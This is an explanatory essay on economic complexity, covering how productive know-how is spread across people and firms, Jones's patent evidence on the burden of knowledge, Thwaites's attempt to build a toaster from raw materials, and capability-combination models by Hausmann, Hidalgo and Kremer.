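# Economic complexity: productive know-how spread across people and firms, and whether an AI collective could hold it

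## The limit on what one person or one firm can know how to do

Economic complexity is a field of economics that treats an economy as a store of productive know-how, spread over many people and firms, and estimates how much of it a place holds from what the place makes. Ricardo Hausmann, a development economist at Harvard, and César Hidalgo, a physicist by training who leads a centre for the study of collective learning in Toulouse and Budapest, developed it with several colleagues from about 2006 on. They wanted to explain the income gap between rich and poor countries. Hausmann's lecture slides, *Collective Knowhow* (2014), put the richest country of 1776 at about four times the income of the poorest. In 2008, income per head in the United States was 387 times that of the Democratic Republic of Congo at market prices, and 145 times after adjusting for price differences between the two countries.

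Hausmann's explanation is that people in rich countries have collectively learned to make things that none of them could make alone. This assumes a fairly tight limit on what one person can know how to do. Without that limit, a patient enough person could master a whole industry, and it would matter much less how a society distributes its specialists and brings them together.

### Know-how, information and tools

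Anyone can look up how to identify the decay in a tooth, remove it and fill the hole. Hausmann asks his audience whether they would then do the job themselves or look for a dentist. The web page provides information, but the dentist has know-how, which Hausmann defines as the competence to perform a task, and which she got from years of practice on real teeth. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), the field's standard introduction, treats a tube of toothpaste as a vehicle for what chemists know about sodium fluoride, since even a child who has never heard of fluoride benefits from that knowledge twice a day.

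Products and documents are easy to ship, but know-how mostly moves when the people who have it move, or when others work beside them long enough to pick it up. Somalia has mobile phone service, as Hausmann points out, but that doesn't mean it could make the phones.

In *A New Perspective on Economic Growth*, an excerpt from his 2015 book *Why Information Grows*, Hidalgo goes further and separates information from meaning altogether. He defines information as physical order, such as the arrangement of ink on a page or of parts in a bicycle. Meaning arises only when someone with the right background interprets it. The words "September 11" make most Americans think of 2001 and most Chileans think of the 1973 coup. Similarly, a dental manual is of little use to a reader who doesn't already have a good deal of the know-how.

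Know-how does not require understanding. People speak their first language fluently without being able to state its grammar. Know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. In the weak version of the idea, used by Hausmann and colleagues, tacit knowledge is slow and expensive to pass on. In the strong version, which Hidalgo (2025) gives in *The Infinite Alphabet*, people cannot write it down or communicate it in words and pictures at all. The economic argument needs only the weak version. If dentistry takes years to learn, most dentists will not also learn to farm, even if someone could write a perfect manual of dentistry.

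Tools can also take over work that used to require a person's know-how. Hausmann's examples are Google Translate doing the work of a translator and a kiosk doing the work of a shop employee. Customers then need less from other people, though somebody must still know how to build and maintain the tools.

### From the division of labour to the division of knowledge

In their rereading of Adam Smith, Hausmann and colleagues argue that specialisation matters because it gives people access to more knowledge than any of them could hold. If so, a lone worker may be unable to make a product at all, as attempts to build a toaster from raw materials suggest. Smith's own reasons for the power of the division of labour, with which he opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), had mostly to do with speed. A worker who repeats one operation gets quicker at it, loses no time changing tasks and may think of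 a machine to help. On that account, a lone worker could still make the product, but more slowly.

Hausmann and colleagues illustrate the point with an Inuit community. An Arctic hunter must know a great deal, and most outsiders would die without that knowledge. But each hunter knows much the same things, so the community as a whole knows little more than any one member. In a modern society, each person knows a small part of what the society knows, and the parts differ. A million people who all know different things can together know up to a million times as much as a million who all know the same things, without anyone being cleverer. Hausmann and colleagues don't measure either society, and a real country falls somewhere in between, since it needs thousands of dentists who know roughly the same thing.

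Universities have adjusted to the growth of knowledge by dividing it into more subjects, while the American undergraduate degree has reportedly stayed at four years for four centuries. Philosophy split into natural and moral philosophy, natural philosophy into physics, chemistry and biology, and those into genetics, ecology and other fields. The US government's 2010 classification lists 840 occupations, 78 of them in healthcare, and even those categories are coarse. Hidalgo roughly estimates that 1,000 industries and 1,000 occupations make a million combinations, since a chemist in a sweet factory does not know what a chemist at a copper mine knows. With a billion workers in the world, each combination has about a thousand people on average.

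### Personbytes and firmbytes

A personbyte is Hausmann and Hidalgo's term for the most know-how that one person can hold. Making a product that needs 100 personbytes takes at least 100 people who each know something different, either in one firm or spread across a network of firms.

Even a shirt takes the know-how of several people. Someone has to design it, buy the fabric, cut and sew it, and pack, brand, market and distribute it, while others raise money, hire staff and coordinate the work. Some of this know-how can be imported in materials, as when a shirtmaker buys foreign cloth and so uses what weavers know without employing a weaver. People near where the shirts are made must have the rest.

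Hausmann cites figures from the economists Klenow and Hsieh that put the average American employee in an organisation of 100 people and the average Indian employee in one of 4, and he asks how many personbytes four people can put into a product. But the figures do not show which way the cause runs. Scarce credit or slow courts could also keep firms small, and small firms would then give people little chance to specialise.

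Firms also have a limit, which Hidalgo calls the firmbyte. Farago (2017), in a review of *Why Information Grows*, explains it as the point at which a firm does better to collaborate with another firm than to develop everything in-house. The test case is the Ford Motor Company's River Rouge plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where Henry Ford tried to gather as much of car-making as he could, from steel and glass to final assembly. When it was completed in 1927, the plant covered 16 million square feet and employed around 100,000 people. *Fordism and the City* (2026), a book about the plant, calls it a "technological city" that generated enough fuel gas for 1.5 million people but had no residents.

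Ford's approach looked like the future, but General Motors, the more adaptable company, soon took the lead in the industry. Ford also tried to set up a rubber plantation the size of Connecticut in the Brazilian Amazon, and it failed outright. Hidalgo's explanation is that the company's know-how was in networks of people in Michigan, and Ford could not move it to the Amazon.

The Rouge proves less than it seems to about the limit on what one firm can know how to do. The plant went on making cars for decades, and the first Mustang came off its line in 1964, according to Assembly Magazine's *Ford's Rouge Assembly Plant Turns 100* (2019). So one firm could hold a very large part of the know-how needed to make a car, though it could not also change as fast as its rival. Nor do 100,000 workers amount to 100,000 personbytes, since an assembly line puts many people on the same job. The firmbyte depends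 on how making something in-house compares with buying it from others, so it shifts whenever suppliers improve or coordination costs fall, and it can't be inferred from the size of a factory.

### Inventors and the burden of knowledge

The best systematic evidence for a limit on what one person can know how to do comes from Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones 2008, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009), he observes that people are born knowing very little and that the frontier of knowledge moves further away as knowledge accumulates. Each generation of inventors therefore has to learn more before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and find colleagues for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor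 joined him, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Team size was easy to measure because a patent names its inventors. The average rose from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per patent, with an upward trend in all 36 technological categories.

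Specialisation was harder to measure, because the patent office sorts patents, not inventors, into technical classes. Jones looked at inventors who worked alone and measured how often their next patent was in a different one of the office's 414 classes. The data stop in 1999, so long gaps between patents would be missing from the later years, making inventors look more specialised than they were. To avoid this, he kept only pairs of applications within three years of each other. Slightly over half of these inventors switched class, and the probability of a switch fell by about 6 per cent of its value per decade.

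Patents do not give inventors' birth dates, so he looked up the names and postcodes of 224,152 inventors on a public website of birthdays and found a unique match for 56,281. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, from 1985 on, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade.

He then compared fields, measuring depth by the number of earlier patents in the tree of citations behind each new one. Inventors in deeper fields worked in bigger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But inventors in deep fields did not start later. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology.

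That is odd if deep fields take more learning, and Jones explains it with a model of career choice. He treats the knowledge behind a field as a circle with a circumference of 1. A would-be inventor chooses a stretch of it, of breadth *b*. In a field of depth *D*, the amount to learn is *b* × *D*, and the education required is *E* = (*bD*)^ε, where ε is a positive constant. People choose fields freely, so newcomers enter whichever pays better until lifetime incomes are equal. Inventors of the same generation then find the same *E* worthwhile in every field, so *bD* is the same everywhere and *b* shrinks in proportion as *D* grows. Carrying out an idea requires knowledge of the whole circle, so a team needs 1/*b* members, rounded up. Someone who finds it worthwhile to learn 10 units covers half the circle in a field of depth 20 and needs one colleague. In a field of depth 50, the same 10 units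 cover a fifth of the circle, and the team has five members.

As productivity grows, invention becomes more valuable and justifies longer study, so inventors start later. The range of what each one knows still narrows if the field deepens faster than the extra study can cover. Jones thinks this may also explain why research employment rose so steeply in the twentieth century while productivity growth did not speed up.

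Jones's sample with birth dates is not random, because postcodes appear almost only on patents that inventors kept in their own names. Such patents make up 98 per cent of the matched patents but 17 per cent of all patents. Most of these inventors' other patents belonged to organisations, though, so they were not all independent inventors. Jones also concedes that each trend on its own could have another cause. For example, cheaper telephone calls and flights might enlarge teams. His case rests on the combination of trends. If the frontier were standing still, people who study longer should end up broader, but he found them studying longer and ending up narrower. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) reports a matching trend, with people producing notable inventions and ideas at later ages and over a shrinking part of their lives.

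The model sets no limit on how much a person can learn. In it, inventors stop studying when they would give up more than they gained from another year. The patents are good evidence that learning takes up a valuable share of a limited life, but they don't show that there is a limit to how much a mind can hold.

### Learning that flattens, know-how that fades

In *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, a Thought Economics interview about his 2025 book, Hidalgo says that the knowledge of individuals, teams and even firms grows and then saturates. He names the pattern after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied learners in a typing class in the 1910s. Performance rises roughly with the square root of practice, so doubling performance takes four times as much practice.

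Whole industries keep improving after individual firms level off. Hidalgo points out in *The Infinite Alphabet* that the United States made 1.3 million transistors in 1954, while a single iPhone 14 contains 16 billion. He attributes this growth to firms replacing one another. When one firm's method stops improving, another firm takes its place with a different method and a new learning curve.

A square-root learning curve flattens but never stops rising, so it doesn't imply that skill saturates, and any ceiling has to come from something else, such as the length of a career. Psychologists also dispute the curve's shape. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 1981 that learning everywhere follows a power law, the family of curves that includes the square root. Karl Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu question this in *Human learning* and discuss sums of exponential curves as an alternative.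 Murre and Chessa (2011) proved in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* that averaging many exponential curves can produce a power curve. Because an exponential learning curve levels off at a maximum, the smooth average of a typing class cannot settle whether each typist has a ceiling.

Hidalgo's account also covers forgetting. He estimates that people lose about 3 to 6 per cent of their know-how a month when they stop using it, and calls this nearly 50 per cent a year. Compounded, the monthly range gives 31 to 52 per cent a year, so his annual figure fits only the upper end. Staff turnover speeds up the loss. He thinks a country that once built subways or nuclear plants and then stopped for twenty years is back at the start of the learning curve. His favourite example of preserving know-how is the Ise shrine in Japan, which builders reconstruct every twenty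 years with a crew that mixes veterans of the last rebuilding with people who will do the next.

Slow learning and steady forgetting together limit how much a person can know how to do, even with unlimited storage. Suppose someone gains a fixed amount *L* of know-how each month and loses a share *d* of the stock. The stock stops growing when the loss equals the gain, at *L*/*d*. With *d* at 3 per cent, that is about 33 months' worth of learning, and at 6 per cent about 17. These figures are only illustrative, since Hidalgo's rates are not estimates for one person's whole repertoire and skills in daily use hardly fade. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that working hours set the limit, because people must keep practising skills to retain them.

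### A unit that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured a personbyte, and it is hard to see how anyone would. Hausmann and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for countries in *How Do We Measure Economic Complexity?*, the *Atlas*'s section on measurement. They write that there is no direct way to look at a country and know how much knowledge it contains, so they infer it from what the country makes.

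Better instruments would not fully solve the problem of measuring personbytes, because bytes are interchangeable and know-how is not. That difference is the main theme of Hidalgo's own later book. In *The Rise of Knowledge Economics*, published in Scientific American, he writes that knowledge cannot simply be added, because it overlaps and comes in discrete chunks, and he leaves open whether anyone will ever measure a nation's knowledge as accurately as its GDP. Counting a dentist and a welder as two personbytes therefore only counts the people. The term can also be circular. If a product "needs more than one personbyte" just because no one person can make it, the word explains nothing. Jones's study helps here because it measured depth of knowledge from citations, separately from team size.

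The idea of the personbyte can still support arguments that don't depend on measuring it. If a trade takes years to learn and has little in common with other trades, a product that draws on a hundred trades will need many people, however much one person can know. The idea also supports the claim that as a field deepens, each person covers less of it. But it can't support a numerical estimate, because saying that a country or a machine has so many million personbytes is only a way of counting people.

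### Know-how or brains

Much of this limit looks biological, and that part might not apply to something other than a person. People are born knowing almost nothing, take in information slowly, forget what they do not use, and die. Jones suspects that physiology limits how fast one generation can teach the next. He allows that better teaching could help, as could a scientific revolution that simplified a field and left less to learn.

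The limit on what one person can know how to do may come partly from know-how itself, not only from human brains. Hidalgo compares copying know-how to moving a thousand-piece jigsaw from one table to another with bare hands, because the pieces are worth little out of their arrangement. Some know-how has never been written down, and some comes only from doing the task, as when a dentist works on real teeth or a welder on real steel. Engineers can exactly copy the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that store what it has learned), so each new copy doesn't have to start from nothing. But a copy contains only what the original learned, so a person or machine must first have done the welding.

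## Building a toaster or a pencil from raw materials

Writers who argue that a lone worker could not make even a simple modern product usually cite a student's attempt to build a toaster from raw materials or an essay about a pencil.

### Leonard Read's pencil

Leonard Read, founder of the free-market Foundation for Economic Education in the United States, wrote *I, Pencil* (1958) in the voice of an ordinary wooden pencil, the Mongol 482. Its cedar came from northern California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon, its clay from Mississippi and the pumice in its eraser from Italy. A factory with $4 million of machinery and buildings turned these into pencils. Read also credits the people who mined ore for the loggers' saws, the harbour pilots who guided the graphite ships and the growers of the coffee the loggers drank.

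Read argues that no one knows how to make a pencil. Millions of people contribute to it, and each of them, including the president of the pencil company, supplies only a tiny part of the know-how. Nobody directs them all, and hardly any of them work because they want a pencil. They trade what they know how to do for other things they need. Read infers that people combine their know-how productively when they are free to exchange it, and that governments should therefore remove obstacles and otherwise leave people alone.

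The first claim is true if making a pencil includes making the saws and the ships. But Read gets to millions by counting everyone who helped anyone who helped. By that rule, a hand-carved wooden spoon also takes millions of people, because people supply the carver's coffee too. The count reflects how connected the economy is, but it is a poor measure of how much know-how a pencil needs. Many of the millions do the same job, and others, such as the people who supply the loggers' coffee, are easy to do without.

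The fact that nobody knows the whole process is not enough to support the political conclusion. Read says that no individual has enough know-how to deliver a nation's mail, yet the US government's post office was delivering it. An organisation with managers can therefore also combine know-how that no single member has in full. Whether markets do this better than planners is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what people can learn from prices, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945.

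### Thomas Thwaites's toaster

Half a century after Read described how other people made a pencil, Thomas Thwaites, a postgraduate design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to make a toaster from raw materials himself. He got the idea from a Douglas Adams novel in which an Englishman, stranded on a planet without modern technology, finds that he can make a sandwich but not a toaster.

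Thwaites bought the cheapest toaster he could find, a £3.94 two-slice model from the British chain Argos, because he expected a cheap toaster to have few parts. In his book *The Toaster Project* (Thwaites, 2011), he says he took it apart into 157 pieces, or 404 counting smaller bits such as the 42 strands of copper in each wire of the power cord. He estimated that it contained at least 38 materials, including 17 metals and 18 plastics, and thought a chemist might find more than a hundred. *How to make a toaster*, an article in the Independent (Usborne, 2009), puts the number of materials at 36.

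His rules were to make every part from scratch, to do the work himself and to end up with something that resembled the toaster from the shop. At first he also meant to use only tools from before the industrial revolution. Reviews differ on whether the materials had to be British. Savidge (2025), in *The Toaster Project*, a review of the book, lists this as a rule, while Core77's *Book Review The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* instead lists working on a domestic scale.

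In November 2008 Thwaites emailed Jan Cilliers, a professor of mineral processing at Imperial College London, who gave him lunch the same day. Cilliers remembered toasters with little doors that turned the bread when opened, and said one of those would be much simpler to make. He assumed that the new toaster would not pop up, but Thwaites said he would quite like it to.

Thwaites could not collect a hundred materials in the time he had, so he cut the list to steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. Most toasters have heating elements of nickel and chromium, but extracting chromium produces a toxic by-product. He planned to use Constantan instead, an alloy of about 55 per cent copper and 45 per cent nickel. He also decided to make the plug pins from copper rather than brass, which would have required zinc.

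For iron, he took a train to Clearwell Caves in Gloucestershire, a former mine turned tourist attraction, and came home with a suitcase of ore. According to Usborne, the ore came from a display case. Modern metallurgy textbooks were no help because they are written for people with a smelting plant. Thwaites worked instead from *De re metallica*, a sixteenth-century treatise, and built a furnace from a chimney pot, a metal dustbin and a leaf blower. After a day and half a night of smelting, he had a heavy black lump that was magnetic but shattered when he hammered it.

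He then found a 2001 patent for smelting iron with microwaves and tried to copy the industrial process in a kitchen microwave oven. Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* quotes him as saying that careless experiments ruined one oven before careful ones produced a blob of iron about the size of a 10p coin. He repeated the process until he had enough iron for the frame of the grill, ruining three ovens in all. He never managed to make steel, so the toaster had no spring.

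Copper and mica were easier to obtain. A retired geology professor took Thwaites into an old copper mine on the island of Anglesey, in Wales, where the water had dissolved copper from the rock. Thwaites carried some of the water home and extracted the copper by electrolysis, passing an electric current through it so that the copper collected on a metal rod. He cast the plug pins in a mould cut from cuttlefish. He travelled to the Knoydart peninsula in Scotland for mica, the heat-resistant mineral that holds the heating element, and hacked it out of the rock with a penknife.

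He could not make plastic from crude oil. He asked the oil company BP to fly him to a rig to collect a jug of it, without success. The oil would not have helped much, because making polypropylene, a common plastic, takes about 200 pounds per square inch of pressure, and most pressure cookers reach about 15. He made a substitute from potato starch, but it cracked in its wooden mould and snails ate some of it. He then melted down a baby seat and a plastic tub from a rubbish dump and poured them into the mould, reasoning that waste plastic was by now a kind of rock that he could mine.

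He had two weeks left when he started on the nickel. Britain had no working nickel mine, and the one in Finland was five days' drive away, according to *The Cost of Convenience*, a profile in Metropolis magazine. He bought 11 commemorative Canadian coins, which were almost pure nickel, on eBay and made them into wire, although Canadian law forbids melting coins.

The project took Thwaites nine months and 1,900 miles of travel. It cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original, without counting his time. The finished toaster had 23 parts according to Metropolis, or 28 according to Usborne, and had no timer. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009), published when he exhibited it that June, called it a working toaster, although he had not yet switched it on.

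He did so later that summer, in front of an audience in Rotterdam. Next Nature's *How to grow your own toaster* (2009) reported that the circuit burned out immediately and left only a smell of toast. Thwaites told Usborne that the toaster worked for about half a second, but in his talk *How I built a toaster* (Thwaites, 2010) he said about five seconds. The element got hot and melted, and the bread came out warm at best. Make's *Text Tool*, a review of the book, says he was too scared to use mains electricity and tested the toaster on a desktop power supply, while Core77 mentions a battery. These were probably separate, safer tests, because Thwaites repeatedly described sending 240 volts through bare copper wires.

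### What an adviser could have fixed

Thwaites failed because he lacked know-how, tools or materials, or because he was working on too small a scale for the method. These causes call for different remedies. An adviser who could answer any question about mining, chemistry and electricity, but could not do physical work or provide materials, could have supplied only the know-how. The table sorts his main failures by cause and estimates what such an adviser would have changed. The estimates rest on reasoning, and nobody has tested them.

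| What went wrong | Main cause | Would the adviser have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Iron from the furnace shattered | Know-how | Probably, after some practice |
| Potato plastic cracked | Know-how | Yes, by ruling it out or improving the recipe |
| Heating element melted | Know-how | Yes |
| Wires had no insulation | Materials | Yes, by suggesting a substitute |
| No plastic from crude oil | Tools and materials | No |
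| No nickel from ore | Materials | No |
| No steel spring | Scale and know-how | Perhaps |
| Cost about 300 times the shop price | Scale | Only in part |

The melted element was the easiest failure to prevent. The heat a wire gives off each second equals the voltage squared divided by the wire's resistance, so a wire with too little resistance overheats. Thwaites had planned to use Constantan, but his press text in Dezeen lists only nickel for the element, and nickel conducts electricity several times better. If he used plain nickel, a wire of the size that suited Constantan would have produced several times too much heat. An adviser could have told him to make the wire longer and thinner, or to lower the voltage. Thwaites planned to try the toaster again in America, on 110 volts, which would have cut the initial heating to about a fifth.

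Thwaites lacked the knowledge, not the material, to insulate his toaster's wires. He never managed to make plastic for them, and Kew Gardens, London's botanical garden, would not let him tap its rubber trees. But cloth would have worked, at least for a short and careful test, and nineteenth-century electricians often wrapped their wires in cotton or silk.

Iron is a harder case. In Science Friday's radio interview *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011), Thwaites said he didn't have "the skills and the wisdom" for smelting, which he called more art than science. This is tacit knowledge in the weak sense, slow but not impossible to pass on. He thought he would probably have succeeded with the furnace after a few more tries. An adviser watching the fire might have reduced the number of tries, but Thwaites would still have needed some.

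Thwaites also had advisers, including the geology professor in Wales, a plastics recycling company in Manchester, and Cilliers, who talked him through steelmaking and then sent him to the library. This was useful, but Cilliers' field is industrial mineral processing, and Thwaites needed someone who had smelted iron in a back garden.

Even with better advice, Thwaites would have faced the problem of scale. He found that the smaller the quantity he wanted to make, the older the method he had to use. Modern industry makes steel in vast amounts, and in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* he said that making a little at home was extremely difficult. When Aaron Britt, in an interview also titled *The Toaster Project*, asked how he would bring the cost down, he suggested making 10,000 toasters at once. If his whole budget had been set-up cost, it would have come to about 12p a toaster.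 Materials would have added a good deal, but he would not have had to repeat most of his spending, such as on trips and ruined microwave ovens, for each toaster.

Thwaites is more pessimistic about advice. In a comment on his web page, also called *The Toaster Project* (Thwaites, 2010), he discusses a friend's story about someone who has all the knowledge and skill needed to make a smartphone. The limit then becomes how fast that person can move. Thwaites doubts that anyone could finish a smartphone in a lifetime, "even with perfect knowledge", and adds, "Let alone a toaster." His doubt is plausible for a smartphone but seems too gloomy for a toaster, unless the maker also has to walk to every mine and make every tool. Thwaites got most of the way to a crude toaster in nine months with very little relevant training.

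The adviser's best suggestion would probably have been to build a different toaster. Cilliers' model with doors needed no pop-up mechanism, and Thwaites wouldn't have needed oil if he had left out the plastic case. General Electric was already selling a successful electric toaster in 1909, long before most household plastics existed. Much of what defeated Thwaites came from the requirement that his toaster resemble one designed for factory machines.

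### A sandwich and a light bulb

In 2015 Andy George, who makes the YouTube series *How to Make Everything*, did the same with a sandwich, which Adams's stranded hero could make. The chicken sandwich took him six months and $1,500. According to his list, reproduced by Laughing Squid, he grew the vegetables, ground flour from wheat, milked a cow to make cheese, collected honey and killed a chicken. He called the result "not bad".

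Unlike Thwaites, George ended up with a product that worked. Food is a much easier case because households made bread and cheese for centuries, so the methods already suit one person in a kitchen. George still needed other people's know-how. Bangor Daily News (2015) reports that he flew to collect the sea water for his salt, so he relied on an aircraft, its crew and an airport. Even someone who raised the cow from a calf would have started with an animal that farmers had bred for milk over thousands of years.

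A television company asked Thwaites to make more things from scratch, and he chose an electric hover mower, a pair of trainers and a light bulb. On Science Friday, he said that Thomas Edison may have blown his own glass, but a bulb also needs a vacuum, and he wondered whether Edison had made his own pump.

Any such project has to accept some existing tools. Thwaites had already given up on using only pre-industrial tools when he took the train to the iron mine, and he later used mains electricity, a leaf blower, Wikipedia and a wire-making machine in a jewellery department. He admits on his web page that he "cheated quite a lot" and argues that the cheating made the project more interesting, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. He relied on thousands of other specialists and still could not make a toaster that toasted, which strengthens the case that one person could not do it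 alone. But because he chose what to allow himself as he went along, we cannot tell from his results how much know-how he borrowed.

### One person and the smallest group

These projects are good evidence about what one person can make. Thwaites was clever and determined, had expert help and had access to most of what London sold, yet he could not reproduce a £4 appliance in nine months. Lack of time only partly explains this, because working longer hours with the tools he had would not have given him some of what he was missing, such as pressure equipment. Someone with decades to spare could learn to build that too, but would forget earlier trades while learning new ones.

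Both works are very weak evidence about the smallest group that could succeed. One person's failure shows only that the task needed more than that person, with that training and deadline. Read's millions are no better as an upper limit, because he counted everyone who took part, whether or not they were necessary. The smallest group that could build a crude toaster could be a few dozen people or many thousands, and neither work helps to tell which.

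Thwaites was a beginner at everything he attempted. An electrician, a potter to make a heatproof base, and a metalworker who had smelted iron in a small furnace could probably have prevented most of the failures caused by his lack of know-how. They would also have had the hands-on skill that his adviser could not provide. Three or four such people might make a crude toaster if they could buy tools and start from refined metals. Making the tools as well would take many more people, and others would have to grow their food.

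An economy needs fewer people than the sum of those needed for each product, because the same people can contribute to several. People who can make good steel can supply the toaster's spring, the pressure vessel for making plastic, and the saws for a pencil factory. A group that can already make toasters therefore needs fewer extra people to make pencils. Counting the contributors to a single product, as Read did, misses this sharing.

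The design matters just as much, because a group allowed to make a 1909 toaster needs fewer kinds of know-how than one that must copy a modern Argos model. A proper test of group size would fix the product, the deadline and what the group may buy, and vary the number of people and their training. Thwaites worked alone, and changed the product and what he allowed himself to buy whenever he got stuck.

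## Products as combinations of capabilities

Different products often draw on the same know-how, so researchers in economic complexity describe each product by the capabilities it needs. A capability is any distinct productive input that a place may have or lack, such as a skill, a technology or a working port.

### Letters and words

Hausmann and colleagues compare capabilities to the lettered tiles in the board game Scrabble, and products to the words players make from them. A player who holds A, C and R can write CAR or ARC, and a player with more letters can write more words. Unlike in the real game, players have plenty of copies of every letter they hold, because a country that knows how to keep accounts can do so for shoe factories and banks at the same time.

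The number of possible words grows much faster than the number of letters. In *Digging into Data*, slides from Harvard's Growth Lab, White and Cheston (2024) count 1 word from one letter, 4 from three, 9 from four and 595 from ten. The fourth letter adds five words, while each of the last six adds nearly a hundred on average. The counts depend on which letters the player holds, since ten consonants would make hardly any words. Yildirim and Moscatelli (2024) note in *How Can Scrabble Guide Policymaking?* that not every combination of letters is a word.

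### The model

The rule behind the analogy is that a country can make a product only if it has all the capabilities the product requires. Hidalgo and Hausmann first stated it in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). Hausmann and Hidalgo turned it into a model in *The Network Structure of Economic Output* (2011). One table in the model shows which capabilities each country has, and another shows which capabilities each product requires. Nobody can observe either table, so the model fills both at random. A country has any given capability with probability *r*, and a product requires it with probability *q*.

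Capabilities here are only the inputs a country must have at home, so imported cloth does not count. Some are common to many products and others are specific to a few. A shoe factory and a circuit-board company both need accountants and cleaners, but only the shoe factory needs people who can cut and glue leather.

If a product needs *n* capabilities and a place has each of them independently with probability *r*, the chance that it has them all is *r*^*n*. This is also the expected share of such products that the place can make. For products that need 10 capabilities, raising *r* from 0.50 to 0.55 increases that share from about 0.10 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it from about 35 per cent to 60 per cent, a gain about 160 times as large in percentage points.

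Capabilities are complementary, meaning they are worth more together, so lacking one lowers the value of the rest. A new capability helps a place only with products for which it already has everything else, and a place with many capabilities has far more of those products.

### The quiescence trap

A poor country with few capabilities gains almost nothing from one more, so it has little reason to acquire it and stays where it is. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the quiescence trap. In their example, the world has 50 capabilities and the average product needs 30. A country with 5 capabilities would gain nothing from one or two more and probably nothing from 10 or 15, but they expect large returns for a country with 40 or more.

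Their formula is harsher than that. If a country has *k* of the *N* capabilities that exist, the share of all products it can make is

(1 − *q*(1 − *k*/*N*))^*N*

A capability blocks a product if the product needs it (probability *q*) and the country lacks it (probability 1 − *k*/*N*). The outer bracket is therefore the probability that a given capability does not block the product, and the country can make the product only if none of the *N* capabilities blocks it. With 40 capabilities out of 50 and *q* = 0.6, the country can make about 0.17 per cent of products, and a 41st capability only doubles that share. The last capability brings the largest gain, raising the share from 55 per cent to 100 per cent.

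The trap looks milder, though still severe, when Hausmann and Hidalgo fit the model to real trade data. The model best matches the exports of 129 countries in 772 product classes when there are 80 capabilities, the average country has 87 per cent of them, and the average product needs about 14 capabilities. With those values in the formula, a country that goes from 40 capabilities to 41 gains about a tenth of a product, while one that goes from 70 to 71 gains about 25.

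This is why Hausmann and Hidalgo doubt that a "big push", the coordinated investment that development economists have recommended since the 1940s, would work if it supplied only one capability. The countries that most need the push also lack many others.

However, the calculation assumes that a country acquires its next capability at random. A government or firm that knows which input is missing can choose that one, and Hausmann and Hidalgo expect entrepreneurs to discover missing inputs by trying to make something new. A country that lacks one capability for a simple product can still progress by acquiring it, even if the country's average return is close to zero. The trap is best read as a reason why untargeted investment disappoints in poor countries, since the model does not show that they cannot escape it.

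### One failed step

Michael Kremer, an American economist, had arrived at similar arithmetic by thinking about mistakes. The title of his 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

In Kremer's model, a firm's production process has *n* tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's performance, on average. (This *q* has nothing to do with Hausmann and Hidalgo's.) A skill of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. If *B* is what each worker would produce when everyone works perfectly, and machinery is left aside, the firm's expected output is

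*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *nB*

Because the skills multiply, a weakness in one task lowers the value of good work in all the others. Kremer considers an economy in which skill halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, although workers in the other tasks are as skilled as before. The reward for skill in those other tasks also falls by 75 per cent, so people in those jobs have less reason to study.

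Firms whose other workers are all good will bid the most for a good worker to fill the last job, so skilled people end up working together. Small differences in skill also lead to large differences in output. A product that takes 20 tasks keeps 82 per cent of its value if every worker has a skill of 0.99, but only 36 per cent if every worker has a skill of 0.95.

The two models differ on what rich countries make. In Kremer's model, wages in highly skilled countries are too high for simple products, so those countries leave them to others. Hausmann and Hidalgo object that, in trade data, countries with many exports tend to make what poor countries make as well as products that few others can. Their model has no prices or wages, so they don't explain why high wages fail to drive out the simple products, but they suggest that rich countries may have firms productive enough to survive the competition.

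### What 99 per cent coverage means

Someone with 99 per cent of the know-how for a product may still be far from able to make it. If a product requires 100 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being available, the chance of having them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a product with 500 steps, it is about 0.7 per cent. If the chance for each step rises to 99.9 per cent, these figures rise to about 90 and 61 per cent.

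In Kremer's model, 99 per cent would measure reliability. A team that gets each of 100 steps right 99 times in 100 makes about 37 good products in every hundred and can throw the rest away. In Hausmann and Hidalgo's model, 99 per cent is the share of capabilities a place has, and a place that lacks one required for a product fails every time it tries to make it.

Spare capacity therefore helps with mistakes but not with missing capabilities. Kremer mentions a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. If two people each get a step right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. With such backup at every step, about 95 per cent of 500-step products come out right. But the backup has to notice the first mistake before it spoils the product, and it helps little if it makes the same mistake for the same reason, as when two pilots are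 misled by the same faulty instrument.

The number of steps also depends on how you count them. In Kremer's example, a waiter's work can be counted as one task done with a skill of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill), each done with a skill of about 0.99. The chance of a good dinner is the same either way. Dividing the same work into more steps doesn't make it harder, so 500 steps at 99 per cent are much harder than 100 only if the extra steps add new ways to fail.

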